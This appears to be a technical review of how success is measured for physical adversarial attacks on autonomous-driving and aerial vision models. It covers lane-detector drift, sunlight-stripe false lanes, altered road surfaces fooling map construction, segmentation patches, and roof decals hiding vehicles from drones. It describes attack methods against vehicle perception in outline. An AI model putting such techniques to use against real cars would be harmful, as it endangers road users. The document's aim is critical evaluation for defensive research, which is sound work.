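One pair of images shows how accuracy can mislead. In an attack to the left, SCNN scored 79% although its detected lanes were heavily bent, while PolyLaneNet scored 76% with lanes roughly parallel to the real ones. A parallel line that is 25 pixels off fails the 20-pixel test in every row, but a car following it would still head in the right direction. A line that bends away may pass the test in most rows and still steer the car out of its lane.

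### Problems with the drift rates

Sato and Chen's drift rates also have problems. Even without an attack, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of cases, depending on the detector. They attribute this partly to errors in the motion model and partly to human drivers who didn't keep to the centre.

The published success rates include these cases, so they don't measure success on the attackable subset. For SCNN, 30% is 12 of the 40 trials, and the drawn line succeeded in 23 of the 40. The success rate on the attackable subset of 28 trials could be anywhere from 39% to 82%, depending on how many of the 23 successes were among the other 12.

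A low success rate may also mean that the attack was weak. Drawn lines optimised against PolyLaneNet pushed the car out of its lane, to either side, in 48% of trials. When Sato and Chen tested PolyLaneNet with lines optimised against LaneATT instead, the rate rose to 90%. PolyLaneNet had looked like the most robust detector, but it was vulnerable to lines that the search against it had failed to find.

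The paper seems to have one figure wrong for UltraFast under the query-based patch. It reports a success rate of 50% for drifts to the chosen side and 48% for drifts to either side, but the second can't be lower, because every drift to the chosen side is also a drift to either side. The paper's comparison of transferred attacks gives 93% for the same case, which is more plausible.

In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato measured drift with two scores that need no success threshold. The end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is how far the car strays sideways when the detector steers it through a sequence of frames. The per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD) approximates this from a single frame and takes less computation. Both reflect the size of the error, so drifts of 0.73 and 0.74 metres receive nearly the same score instead of falling on opposite sides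 of a cut-off.

### One car on one road

A score in metres is easier to interpret than one in pixels or degrees of rotation, but it still depends on the car and the road. For a simple model of a car on a straight road, a small constant steering error causes a drift of about

drift = speed² × steering error × time² ÷ (2 × wheelbase)

where the steering error is the angle of the front wheels in radians and the wheelbase is the distance between the axles. An error of 0.1° for 2.5 seconds moves a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres sideways by 1.7 metres at 65 mph. At half that speed the drift is about 0.42 metres. The same error is a success on the highway at full speed and a failure at half speed, although 0.42 metres would be enough on a local road.

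The vehicle's width also matters. In a 3.6-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has to drift 0.9 metres to touch the line, while a truck 2.6 metres wide has to drift only 0.5 metres. A patch that causes a drift of 0.6 metres therefore succeeds against the truck but not the car.

The steering software can also change the result. The original OpenPilot model uses information from earlier frames and combines the detected lane lines with a separate prediction of the driving path. Sato and Chen's four detectors treat each frame separately, and their version of the steering software follows the midpoint between the two lines. The success rates therefore apply to these detectors in this setup, and another car maker could get a different rate using the same detector in a different setup.

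Drift is still a reasonable measure, since a lane-centring system is meant to keep a particular car in its lane. But drift rates are hard to compare across studies unless the studies use the same speed, lane width, vehicle and steering software.

### False lines made of sunlight

A detector can also accept a false line without the car leaving its lane. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes an attack that uses a slotted canopy beside the road. The canopy shades the road, and sunlight through the slots casts bright stripes that resemble lane markings. The researchers first measured how much of each stripe three lane detectors labelled as a lane line. They then ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator and counted safety violations, such as driving off the road or into an oncoming car.

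A single stripe caused no violation in any of the three traffic scenes, even though the lane model detected it as a line. The car treated the space between the stripe and a real line or kerb as drivable, then corrected its path. The researchers had to add a second, parallel stripe to make a complete false lane for the car to follow. If success had been measured by detection of one false line, the single stripe would have counted as a successful attack despite causing no violations.

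With two stripes 35 metres long, the average success rate across the scenes was 93.33%. The researchers tested five speeds from 10 to 60 mph in three scenes, so this probably means that the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 combinations. Higher speeds generally required longer stripes, so the rate depends on the conditions chosen, and testing more slow speeds would probably raise it.

The tests of defences show another way that results on single frames can differ from results in driving. The researchers took frames in which a stripe had fooled a detector and added a filter that tracks lanes over several frames. The filter rejected the false line in 58.5% to 68.0% of these cases, depending on the detector.

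They also tested a real Honda Civic, which followed the stripes into cardboard barriers, but they report no success rate for this test. The drift rule can't apply here because the Civic, at about 1.8 metres wide, is wider than the 1.6-metre mock lane, so the required drift would be negative.

### Unsafe plans, off-road paths and false stops

Some self-driving systems use cameras to build a map of the road as they go, with lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked MapTR, a model that builds such maps, in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. They used an image generator to add shadows, wet patches or other changes to the road surface that hide real boundaries or create false ones. A standard path-finding algorithm then planned a route on the resulting map.

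They report three rates for the planned route:

- The *unsafe-plan rate* is the share of scenes in which the route on the attacked map costs more than the route on the clean map, by any amount.
- The *off-road rate* is the share in which the route crosses a boundary that the model had detected in the clean images.
- The *false-stop rate* is the share in which the route stops more than 5 metres short of its goal or moves more than 3.5 metres sideways from the clean route.

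They compared their attack with an earlier roadside patch, using 100 scenes for each goal:

| Attack and goal | Change in boundaries detected per scene | Unsafe plan | Off-road | False stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Altered road surface, hide boundaries | −4.7 | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Roadside patch, hide boundaries | −1.6 | 95% | 39% | 20% |
| Altered road surface, add boundaries | +1.88 | 93% | 15% | 33% |
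| Roadside patch, add boundaries | −0.06 | 87% | 3% | 5% |

The last row shows why the unsafe-plan rate is a poor measure of danger. The patch hardly changed the number of boundaries and rarely caused an off-road path or a false stop, but 87% of the resulting plans count as unsafe. The path-finding algorithm divides the map into 25-centimetre squares and assigns a penalty of 1 for crossing a free square, 50 for a lane divider and 200 for a boundary. A detour through one extra free square is enough to make a plan "unsafe". The abstract's claim that the attack corrupts 96% of planned trajectories uses this rate, although the off-road and false-stop rates for the same test are 52% and 33%.

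The unsafe-plan rate is even harder to interpret when the goal is to hide boundaries. If a boundary disappears and nothing else on the map changes, the lowest route cost can only stay the same or fall. A route that crosses the missing boundary could therefore be dangerous and still not count as unsafe. The high rates suggest that the attacks also moved or added other lines, or that the researchers calculated the cost differently.

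The off-road rate is more meaningful, but the paper defines it two ways. The main text compares the route with the boundaries the model detected in the clean images, while the appendix compares it with the true road area. If the model misses a boundary even without an attack, a route across it counts as off-road only under the appendix's definition.

Wang and colleagues also planned routes on unaltered images and found off-road rates of up to 28%. They had picked the images on which the model performed worst, so these rates aren't a baseline for the 100 scenes in the attack test, but they show that some off-road routes would occur without an attack.

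For two physical tests, two team members chalked the patterns onto a closed road. The model missed a real lane divider in one test, and in the other it detected a pedestrian crossing and a piece of boundary that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and give no success rate.

They also fed the altered images to VAD, a model that plans a car's path directly from camera images, and measured how far each three-second path moved from the clean one. In the tests meant to add boundaries, the largest deviation averaged 0.714 metres for their attack and 0.738 metres for the roadside patch, which had barely affected the map. Sato and colleagues' highway threshold of 0.735 metres lies between the two. Because even the weak attack shifted the path this far, much of the deviation may be VAD's ordinary response to any change in the images. Testing VAD on images with harmless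 changes would show how much.

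## Segmentation attacks counted by wrong pixels or lost overlap

A segmentation model gives every pixel a class, so an attack can change its predictions for only some pixels. Researchers may measure the share of pixels whose class is wrong or has changed, count the attack as successful on an image when that share reaches a set minimum, report the drop in IoU averaged over classes, or check whether one object's IoU falls below a threshold. The same attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

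Two of the clearest sets of definitions come from papers on digital attacks, which alter the image file rather than the scene in front of the camera. The success rates of digital attacks don't indicate how well a printed object works, but researchers can apply the same definitions to printed objects.

### A minimum share of wrong pixels

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, define an attack pixel success rate (APSR) for a single image:

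APSR = labelled pixels that the model gets wrong under attack ÷ all labelled pixels

The formula excludes pixels that have no true class in the dataset, such as those on the edges of some objects. An attack on an image counts as successful if the APSR is at least 99%, and the ASR is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

Rony and colleagues admit that "choosing a specific threshold is arbitrary", and that a lower one could also leave a poor segmentation. They justify 99% by arguing that their attack reaches it with tiny changes, which makes the result more impressive. On Cityscapes, a public set of street photos taken from a car, the attack fooled one model on every image without changing any colour value by more than 0.55 of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They acknowledge that an ordinary image file couldn't hold these changes exactly, because it stores only whole steps.

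This argument doesn't carry over to printed patches, which can't reach every pixel. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) reports that people and vehicles cover on average 8% of a Cityscapes image. A poster that made all of them vanish and changed nothing else would be extremely dangerous, but it would add only about 8 percentage points to the APSR and so count as a failure.

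The APSR also counts pixels that the model gets wrong without an attack. If a model mislabels 5% of pixels on a clean image, its APSR starts at 5%. That hardly matters when the threshold is 99%, but it would matter at 10%.

The success rate before any attack is much higher in the targeted version, which counts the pixels that receive the label the attacker wants. For Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photos, Rony and colleagues chose "background" as the target for the whole image, so that every object would disappear. But pixels that the model already labels as background count towards the rate. If a photo is 70% background, an attack that does nothing scores about 70%. If the only object covers less than 1% of the photo and the model segments it correctly, the image passes the 99% threshold before the attack begins.

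### Pixels to change and pixels to leave alone

Nakka and Salzmann avoid this problem by scoring two regions separately. Their attacks alter static parts of the image, such as road or buildings, to make the model mislabel nearby people and vehicles. They report the share of pixels whose labels change in the region they want mislabeled, and the share of pixels elsewhere that keep their labels. An attack that does nothing scores 0% on the untargeted version of the first measure and 100% on the second.

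In one test, an attack made the segmentation model PSPNet change its label on 98% of the targeted pixels and give 86% of them the label the attacker wanted. The model's labels stayed the same almost everywhere else. A paper that reports only one of these rates should say whether it counts all changed labels or only changes to the attacker's chosen label.

Both measures use the clean prediction as the reference and ignore the true label. This keeps the model's ordinary errors out of the score, but a pixel that changes from wrong to right counts as a successful attack, just as an image that changes from wrong to right does in the fooling ratio for classifiers.

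Nakka and Salzmann ended each targeted attack once it had fooled 90% of the intended pixels, so the 90% they report for three different models reflects the stopping rule and can't show which model is weakest. They also ran the targeted attacks on only 150 of the 500 validation images, those in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture, so the rates apply to scenes with large or numerous vehicles, not to a single distant car.

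They left the second measure out of their main results because it was above 98% in almost every test. But the remaining errors can still be large relative to the region the attacker wanted to change. If that region covers 8% of an image, a 2% error rate across the rest of the image affects 1.8% of the image, nearly a quarter of the region's area.

### Mean IoU over classes

The usual score for segmentation is mean IoU, the average of the IoU scores for each class, such as road or car. Every class has the same weight, however few pixels it has. Rony and colleagues object that this biases the score towards small regions.

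Suppose an image of 100,000 pixels contains 60,000 pixels of road, 39,000 of building and 1,000 of traffic sign, and the model labels them all correctly. One attack makes the model label the sign as building. The sign's IoU drops to 0, the building's drops to 39,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.975, and the mean IoU is 0.66. Another attack makes the model label 20,000 road pixels as building. The IoU drops to 0.67 for road and 0.66 for building, and the mean is 0.78. The attack on the sign does more damage by mean IoU, even though it mislabels only 1% of the pixels, compared with 20% for the attack on the road.

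Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A missing sign may well matter more to a driver than a ragged patch of road, yet it would barely change a count of wrong pixels. But small objects get the extra weight only if their class is rare. Evaluations usually pool all the pixels of a class across the dataset before calculating its IoU, so one distant pedestrian barely affects the score if the other photos show many pedestrians close up.

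Like the average rotation angle in lane detection, mean IoU also doesn't show how many images the attack spoiled.

### One vehicle under several rules

The fourth measure, the IoU of a single object, gives a success rate if we count the objects whose IoU falls below a threshold. Suppose a vehicle covers 1,000 pixels. Without an attack, the model labels 900 of them as vehicle, along with 50 pixels outside the vehicle. The shared area is 900 pixels and the combined area is 1,050, so the IoU is 0.86. An attack then makes the model miss 400 of the 900 correct pixels. The missed pixels still belong to the true vehicle, so the combined area stays at 1,050 and the IoU drops to 500 ÷ 1,050, or 0.48.

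| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Vehicle's IoU, threshold of 0.5 | 500 ÷ 1,050 = 0.48 | success |
| Wrong pixels on the vehicle, threshold of 99% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | failure |
| Pixels changed, out of those first labelled vehicle | 400 ÷ 950 = 42% | no threshold |
| Relative fall in the vehicle's IoU | 1 − 0.48 ÷ 0.86 = 44% | no threshold |

The second row applies the 99% rule to the vehicle alone. Rony and colleagues apply it to the whole image, where this attack would fail by an even wider margin. A Cityscapes photo has about 2.1 million pixels, so 400 new errors make up 0.02% of the image.

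IoU also counts errors outside the object. If the attack left the 900 correct pixels alone and made the model label another 751 surrounding pixels as vehicle, the IoU would be 900 ÷ 1,801, just under 0.5. The attack would again count as a success, even though it made the predicted vehicle much bigger instead of hiding half of it. The share of wrong pixels on the vehicle would still be 10%, the same as without the attack.

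### The margin above the threshold

With an IoU threshold, whether the same damage counts as a success depends on how well the model segmented the object before the attack. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, two vehicles cover 1,000 pixels each, and the model labels nothing outside them as vehicle. A vehicle with a clean IoU of 0.52 has to lose only 21 pixels of overlap for the attack to succeed, while a vehicle with a clean IoU of 0.95 has to lose 451, almost half of its overlap.

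The same damage therefore produces more successes against models that segment loosely. Suppose two models each find 100 such vehicles with a clean IoU of at least 0.5, and an attack removes 100 correct pixels from every vehicle. The attack succeeds on the vehicles whose clean IoU was below 0.6. If the looser model has 40 vehicles in that range and the tighter one has 5, the success rates are 40% and 5%.

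Limiting the count to the attackable subset doesn't solve this, because a vehicle with a clean IoU of 0.52 is in the subset, and an ordinary sheet of paper might also push it below the threshold. One remedy is to also require a minimum drop, for example that the IoU falls below 0.5 and by at least 0.2. That adds another arbitrary number, but it stops trivial changes from counting as successes. Publishing the distribution of clean IoUs would let readers see how many objects were close to the threshold.

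### Success at every threshold

A paper can also calculate the ASR at every threshold and plot the results as a curve. Suppose a model segments ten vehicles with a clean IoU of 0.80 each. One attack hides four of them completely and leaves the other six untouched. A different attack lowers all ten to 0.48. The average IoU under attack is 0.48 in both cases, but the success rates are very different:

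| IoU threshold | Four vehicles hidden | All ten damaged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the attack that damages all ten vehicles looks far stronger than the other, but at 0.3 it looks harmless. A curve of success rate against threshold would show that it never hides a vehicle completely, while the other attack either hides a vehicle or does nothing to it. The curve would also show whether a published rate depends on a favorable threshold. Here, moving the threshold from 0.48 to 0.49 raises the success rate of the attack that damages all ten vehicles from 0% to 100%.

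A second curve for the same objects without the attack would show the margin effect. It would rise steeply at thresholds close to many objects' clean IoUs. If both curves count all the objects at every threshold, the area between them equals the average drop in IoU per object.

Rony and colleagues keep the 99% threshold fixed and plot how the failure rate falls as the attack is allowed to change the pixels more. On one Cityscapes model, an older attack needed pixel changes of 8 steps out of 255 to succeed on about 75% of images, while theirs succeeded on all of them with less than one step. For printed attacks, the plot could use patch size or distance from the camera instead of the size of the pixel change.

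### Patches and billboards in driving scenes

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches in three increasingly realistic settings. They pasted patches into Cityscapes photos, put them on billboards in the driving simulator CARLA, and printed one as a poster. They attacked three fast models, ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, as well as PSPNet in the Cityscapes test. They measured mean IoU in the first two settings and compared the attack with an unoptimised random patch in all three.

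The *fixed* patches for Cityscapes were optimised in one position, with no changes to their appearance. The *varied* patches were optimised over random changes in size, position and image noise to make them more robust. The fixed patches did more damage in the photos. One that covered 3.8% of the image reduced PSPNet's mean IoU to 0.00, compared with 0.73 for a random patch and 0.79 for no patch.

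For CARLA, they also made a *scene-specific* patch for each of three billboards, using the exact geometry of the scene. The table shows how much lower mean IoU was with the optimised patches than with a random patch. The Cityscapes figures are for the smallest patch, which has the same number of pixels as the CARLA patches. The CARLA figures are averages over the three billboards.

| Model | Cityscapes, fixed | Cityscapes, varied | CARLA, fixed | CARLA, varied | CARLA, scene-specific |
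|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICNet | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BiSeNet | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| DDRNet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The fixed patches had almost no effect on the billboards, so their strong results in the photos did not predict how they would perform there. The varied patches lost about three quarters of their effect on ICNet and BiSeNet, but hardly any on DDRNet. Against these patches, DDRNet was the most robust of the three models in the photos but the least robust in the simulator. The settings differ in other ways, since Nesti and colleagues retrained the models on simulator images and the billboards varied in apparent size. Still, a ranking of models based on pasted patches may not hold on the road.

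Mean IoU is also an unreliable measure in the simulator. Nesti and colleagues note that a class with only a few pixels can have an IoU of 0 and pull the average down. Without any patch, BiSeNet scored a mean IoU of 0.47 in two of the three scenes, so a success rule of "mean IoU below 0.5" would have counted those clean scenes as successful attacks.

### The pixels under the patch

If a pasted patch covers part of the road, the true label of the covered pixels is still "road", even though the image now shows a patch there. Counting those pixels as errors gives the attack credit for hiding the road, which any sheet of paper would also do.

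Nesti and colleagues left these pixels out when optimising their patches, because they wanted to affect the rest of the image. They don't say in the main text whether they also left them out of the mean IoU, but the random-patch results suggest they may have kept them in. In the Cityscapes photos, a random patch lowered ICNet's mean IoU from 0.78 to 0.70 at the smallest size and to 0.60 at the largest, which covers 8.6% of the image. On the simulated billboards, where the patch hides only the billboard, random patches lowered the three models' scores by at most 0.03. Part of the drop in the photos could also come from confusion around the patch. Comparing the attack with a random patch, as in the table above, removes most of this problem.

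When an attack changes few labels, the pixels it covers can account for a large share of them. Nakka and Salzmann placed a rectangle of altered pixels at the centre of each image and counted changed labels over the whole image. For FCN, an older model, a rectangle covering 9% of the image changed 18% of the labels. Up to half of the changed labels may therefore lie inside the rectangle, and Nakka and Salzmann note that FCN's errors stay close to the attacked area. For PSANet, which uses more of the surrounding image to label each pixel, a rectangle of the same size changed 90% of the labels, so most of the changed labels must lie outside it.

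### Printed patches and later tests

For the physical test, Nesti and colleagues took 1,000 photos from a car in their city, used them to optimise a patch against ICNet, and printed it as a poster one metre by two. The poster changed the labels over a significant area, while a printed random patch did not. The change didn't reach distant parts of the image, and it weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. They give example images but no success rate, so the test shows that the effect can survive printing but not how often it does.

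They had trouble finding a quiet street corner where the model predicted well without an attack. Choosing such a corner makes sense because an attack can't spoil labels that are already wrong, but the example then doesn't represent ordinary streets. They conclude that the limited effects cast doubt on the practical importance of these attacks.

*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports a smaller physical test, which used photos of ten arrangements of simple solid shapes, each taken from ten viewpoints. In one example, a printed patch made the model label a cylinder as a cube. The 100 photos provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would, because each arrangement appears in ten of them.

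More recent work has added better comparisons but little physical evidence. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made one patch for each of seven models and tested every patch on every model. Compared with a random patch, each patch lowered mean IoU by 0.04 (ICNet) to 0.39 (BiSeNetV2) on the model it was made for, and by no more than 0.003 on any other model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a car runs would gain almost nothing from these patches.

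Shekhar and colleagues describe their attack as more realistic for self-driving cars, but they tested it only on Cityscapes photos. During optimisation they resized and flipped the photos, then pasted the patch in the centre without altering it. The fixed patches of Nesti and colleagues were similar and stopped working on simulated billboards, so it isn't clear that Shekhar and colleagues' patches would work when printed, even against the models they were optimised on.

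Physical evidence from 2026 is no stronger. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* found a small effect in simulation and detected none in its printed test, though that test could not rule out an effect of that size.

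## Printed roof decals measured against a control

The decal study from the previous section, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had a weak physical result but measures success more carefully than most. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera subtract an ordinary decal's success rate from the attack's, repeat the optimisation to see how much the result depends on chance, and calculate how high the true success rate could still be after a physical test with no successes.

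The attack is a square decal, two metres wide, placed on a vehicle's roof and meant to stop a model from detecting the vehicle in drone images. The main tests use computer-generated images of a simulated city. The researchers optimised the decal on images of seven vehicles and tested it on 2,534 images of three others, a box truck and two pickups. Each test image has one target vehicle, seen from a height of 19 to 63 metres and from anywhere between straight above and 70° to the side.

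They tested eleven models: six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes, four detectors, and CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt describes. They ran CLIPSeg with three prompts, for thirteen test conditions in total. While optimising, they had full access to two models, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, so the results for the other nine measure transfer.

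The decal comes in two versions that differ only in colour. One uses evenly spaced screen colours, and the other uses only colours that the researchers' printer can reproduce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart. The figures below are for the printer-colour version unless stated otherwise.

### Attackable vehicles and net success

A vehicle is attackable if the model finds it in the clean image with an IoU of at least 0.5 and, for detectors, a confidence score of at least 0.5. The attack succeeds if the model fails on the vehicle once the decal is on it, which presumably means the prediction no longer meets these thresholds. As in the standard formula, the ASR counts only attackable vehicles.

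If a model has no attackable vehicles, the researchers call its rate undefined, because a rate of zero would make the model look perfectly robust. This happened when they gave CLIPSeg the prompt "a vehicle seen from above". It didn't outline any vehicle well enough to count, so the decal had nothing to disrupt.

The control is an ordinary cargo marking, pasted at the same size onto the same vehicles. (The abstract calls it an "optimized" control, but the methods and results say repeatedly that it is unoptimised, so the abstract is probably wrong.) Subtracting its rate gives

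net attack success = ASR of the attack − ASR of the control

The control has to match the attack in size because bigger objects do more damage whatever is printed on them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pasted random patches into aerial photos and measured mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1. For a detector trained on one set of car images, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 with a small random patch and to 0.27 with one twice as wide. If a control is smaller than the attack, damage that comes from covering more of the image is wrongly attributed to the optimised pattern.

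Net success has a property that is easy to miss. Both rates have the same denominator, so the vehicles that both objects hide cancel out:

net = (vehicles that only the attack hides − vehicles that only the control hides) ÷ all attackable vehicles

Suppose the attack hides 20 of 100 attackable vehicles and the control hides 15, so the net is 5%. The attack may hide the same 15 vehicles as the control and five more. Or the two objects may hide entirely different vehicles, in which case the choice of object changes the outcome for 35 of them. A small net therefore doesn't show that the pattern has no effect.

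### One decal, twelve results

The same decal produced very different rates in the twelve conditions where the rate exists. Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Type | ASR | Control | Net |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6% |
| FCN-R50 | segmentation | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1% |
| SegFormer-B0 | segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7% |
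| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | segmentation | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | segmentation | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| SegFormer-B2 | segmentation | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | segmentation by prompt | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6% |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | segmentation by prompt | 42.1% | 37.0% | 5.1% |
| RetinaNet | detection | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | detection | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
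| FCOS | detection | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| YOLOv8n | detection | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The mean of the twelve raw rates is 18.6%, but the median is under 6%, because high rates for DeepLabv3 and CLIPSeg raise the mean. The attacker's access to a model doesn't fully explain the results. The decal worked better against DeepLabv3 and FCN-R50, which the researchers hadn't used to make it, than against SegFormer-B0, which they had. It hardly worked against SegFormer-B2, which is from the same family as SegFormer-B0.

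DeepLabv3's rate needs the most care. The paper lists as a limitation that this model finds only 678 of the 2,534 vehicles in the clean images (27%), while FCN-R50 and SegFormer-B2 find 85% to 88%. DeepLabv3's net success rate of 59.6% is a share of those 678, or about 404 vehicles, which is 16% of all the test images. FCN-R50's 18.1% is a share of a much larger subset and is 15% to 16% of all the images. The decal therefore causes about the same number of extra failures in both models, even though DeepLabv3's net success rate is more than three times as high. DeepLabv3's bigger problem is that it misses most vehicles even without a decal. If the vehicles it does find are only just above the IoU threshold, the margin effect described in the previous section would also inflate its rate.

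The control matters for CLIPSeg because an ordinary cargo marking defeats the model on about a third of the attackable vehicles. According to the paper, the raw rates overstate the effect of the optimisation roughly threefold. The overstatement is larger for the decal in printer colours, whose raw rate is four times the net rate with the prompt "a car" and eight times with "a parked car".

### How an ordinary object hides a vehicle

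The detectors' raw rates are low, and most of what they measure is the presence of an object on the roof. The control accounts for 92% of the raw rate for FCOS, 90% for YOLOv8n, 67% for RetinaNet and 38% for Faster R-CNN. (The paper puts the range at one half to nine tenths, which doesn't fit Faster R-CNN.)

An ordinary object on a roof can hide a vehicle by slightly lowering the detector's confidence. The object covers some of the features that the detector relies on and adds others that it may not associate with vehicles. If the confidence was 0.52 without the object, a drop of 0.03 is enough to lose the vehicle. The paper shows examples of successful attacks on RetinaNet that left scores between 0.42 and 0.49. The detector still responded to these vehicles, and the attacks would have failed with a cut-off of 0.4.

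The decal's net success also depends heavily on the choice of control. On SegFormer-B0, the cargo marking hides only 0.1% of the attackable vehicles, but Shrestha and colleagues found that a plain grey square of the same size hides 8.2%. With the grey square as the control, the decal's net success would be 4.5% instead of 12.7%. The cargo marking may do so little because it resembles something real vehicles carry, though the study doesn't test this. Reporting two or three controls would show readers how much the net success depends on this choice.

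Random patterns are another common control. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches onto car roofs in aerial photos. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2% on clean images, 20.0% with a random patch and 6.0% with an optimised one. The random patch therefore caused a drop 72% as large as the optimised patch did. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern. Their results for the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, support this better. The average relative fall in that score was 29% for the random patch and 73% for the optimised one.

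### Angle, height and vehicle

The average for SegFormer-B0, 12.7%, hides a steep decline as the camera moves away from the vertical:

| Angle from vertical | Attackable vehicles | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0° to 10° | 357 | 28.9% |
| 10° to 20° | 217 | 22.6% |
| 20° to 30° | 192 | 17.2% |
| 30° to 40° | 394 | 7.4% |
| 40° to 50° | 328 | 4.0% |
| 50° to 60° | 228 | 0.9% |
| 60° to 70° | 80 | 0.0% |

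The combined rate is about 24% in images taken up to 30° from vertical and about 4% in images taken at larger angles, which contain more than half of the attackable vehicles. A study of the same decal and model could therefore report twice the average rate if it tested only the steeper views, or a third of the average if it tested only the shallower ones.

Height matters even more. The researchers used only near-vertical images for this comparison, so that angle and height wouldn't be mixed up. The numbers of successes follow from their rates:

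| Height | Attackable vehicles | Successes | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 to 30 m | 68 | 47 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 55 | 2 | 3.6% |

Three quarters of the 63 successes come from the lowest altitude band. The pooled success rate is 26%, but a drone that always flew below 30 metres would lose 69% of the vehicles, and one that always flew above 40 metres would lose 5%.

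From higher up, each pixel covers more ground, so the camera blurs the decal's finer details. The roof also looks narrower from the side. The researchers optimised the decal only on views within 8° of vertical, so part of the decline with angle comes from testing it outside that range. The control, a cargo marking, had a rate close to zero at every angle and height, so the decline is specific to the optimised pattern, at least compared with that control. Light made less difference, with rates of 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening.

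The detectors show no such pattern. Their rates stayed at or below 11% at every angle, and the rates for FCOS and YOLOv8n rose at angles above 55°. At 65°, RetinaNet lost 5.5% of the vehicles with the attack and 5.4% with the control. Without the control, a reader might take the 5.5% as evidence that the attack still works from the side.

The filter on test images also affects the average. The researchers kept an image only if the target vehicle covered at least 900 pixels and its roof at least 250. This removed 28% of the images of the three test vehicles, probably mostly ones taken from high up or far to the side. Any attackable vehicles in those images would probably have lowered the average.

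The mix of vehicles also matters, because the box truck makes up 47% of the test images but only 26% of the attackable subset. It appears in 1,199 of the 2,534 images, but SegFormer-B0 finds it well enough to attack in only 474 of them, with an average IoU of 0.59. The pickups are attackable in 1,326 of their 1,335 images.

The model usually segments the truck better with the decal on its roof. The attack raised the truck's IoU by 0.128 on average. A grey square raised it in 96% of cases, and the cargo marking in 98%. The researchers explain that the truck's plain box body gives the model little to recognise, so any object on top adds evidence of a vehicle. The cargo marking raised the IoU by 0.153, more than the attack did, so the optimisation offset only part of this effect. If the researchers had reported only the difference in IoU between the attack and the control, the attack would have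 looked mildly successful, even though it improved the model's segmentation of the truck.

The paper doesn't report success rates by vehicle. If all of the roughly 229 successes on SegFormer-B0 involved pickups, the rate would be 17% for the pickups and zero for the truck, and the published average would depend on how many truck images the test contained.

The ASR also doesn't count trucks that the model detects only with the decal. The model misses the truck in 725 clean images, so those images aren't in the attackable subset, but the decal may lift some of them above the IoU threshold. The classifier identity from the first section, accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), assumes that an attack never corrects a mistake. That assumption is unsafe here, and the model might even find more trucks with the decal than without it.

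### Repeating the optimisation

An optimiser starts from random choices, so each run produces a slightly different decal. Shrestha and colleagues first compared one decal of each version, and the one in printer colours did better on all six fixed-class segmentation models. This was surprising, because its colours are about 46% less vivid than those the attack could use on a screen. They then made two more decals of each version with different random seeds, the numbers that set those random choices. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR of the three runs.

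| Model | Screen colours | Printer colours | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 64.7–66.7% | 76.8–78.5% | no |
| FCN-R50 | 18.0–19.5% | 19.3–22.8% | yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 9.8–11.8% | 12.7–17.2% | no |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 4.5–6.0% | 5.8–6.4% | yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.4–4.2% | 3.0–3.9% | yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.9–1.3% | 1.4–1.8% | no |

In the repeat runs, printer colours kept their advantage on three models. The ranges overlap on FCN-R50 and ConvNeXt-T, and the average on Swin-T now slightly favours screen colours. Screen colours led on all four detectors in the single run, but in the repeats their lead is clear only on FCOS and YOLOv8n. The ranges overlap on RetinaNet and are only 0.04 percentage points apart on Faster R-CNN.

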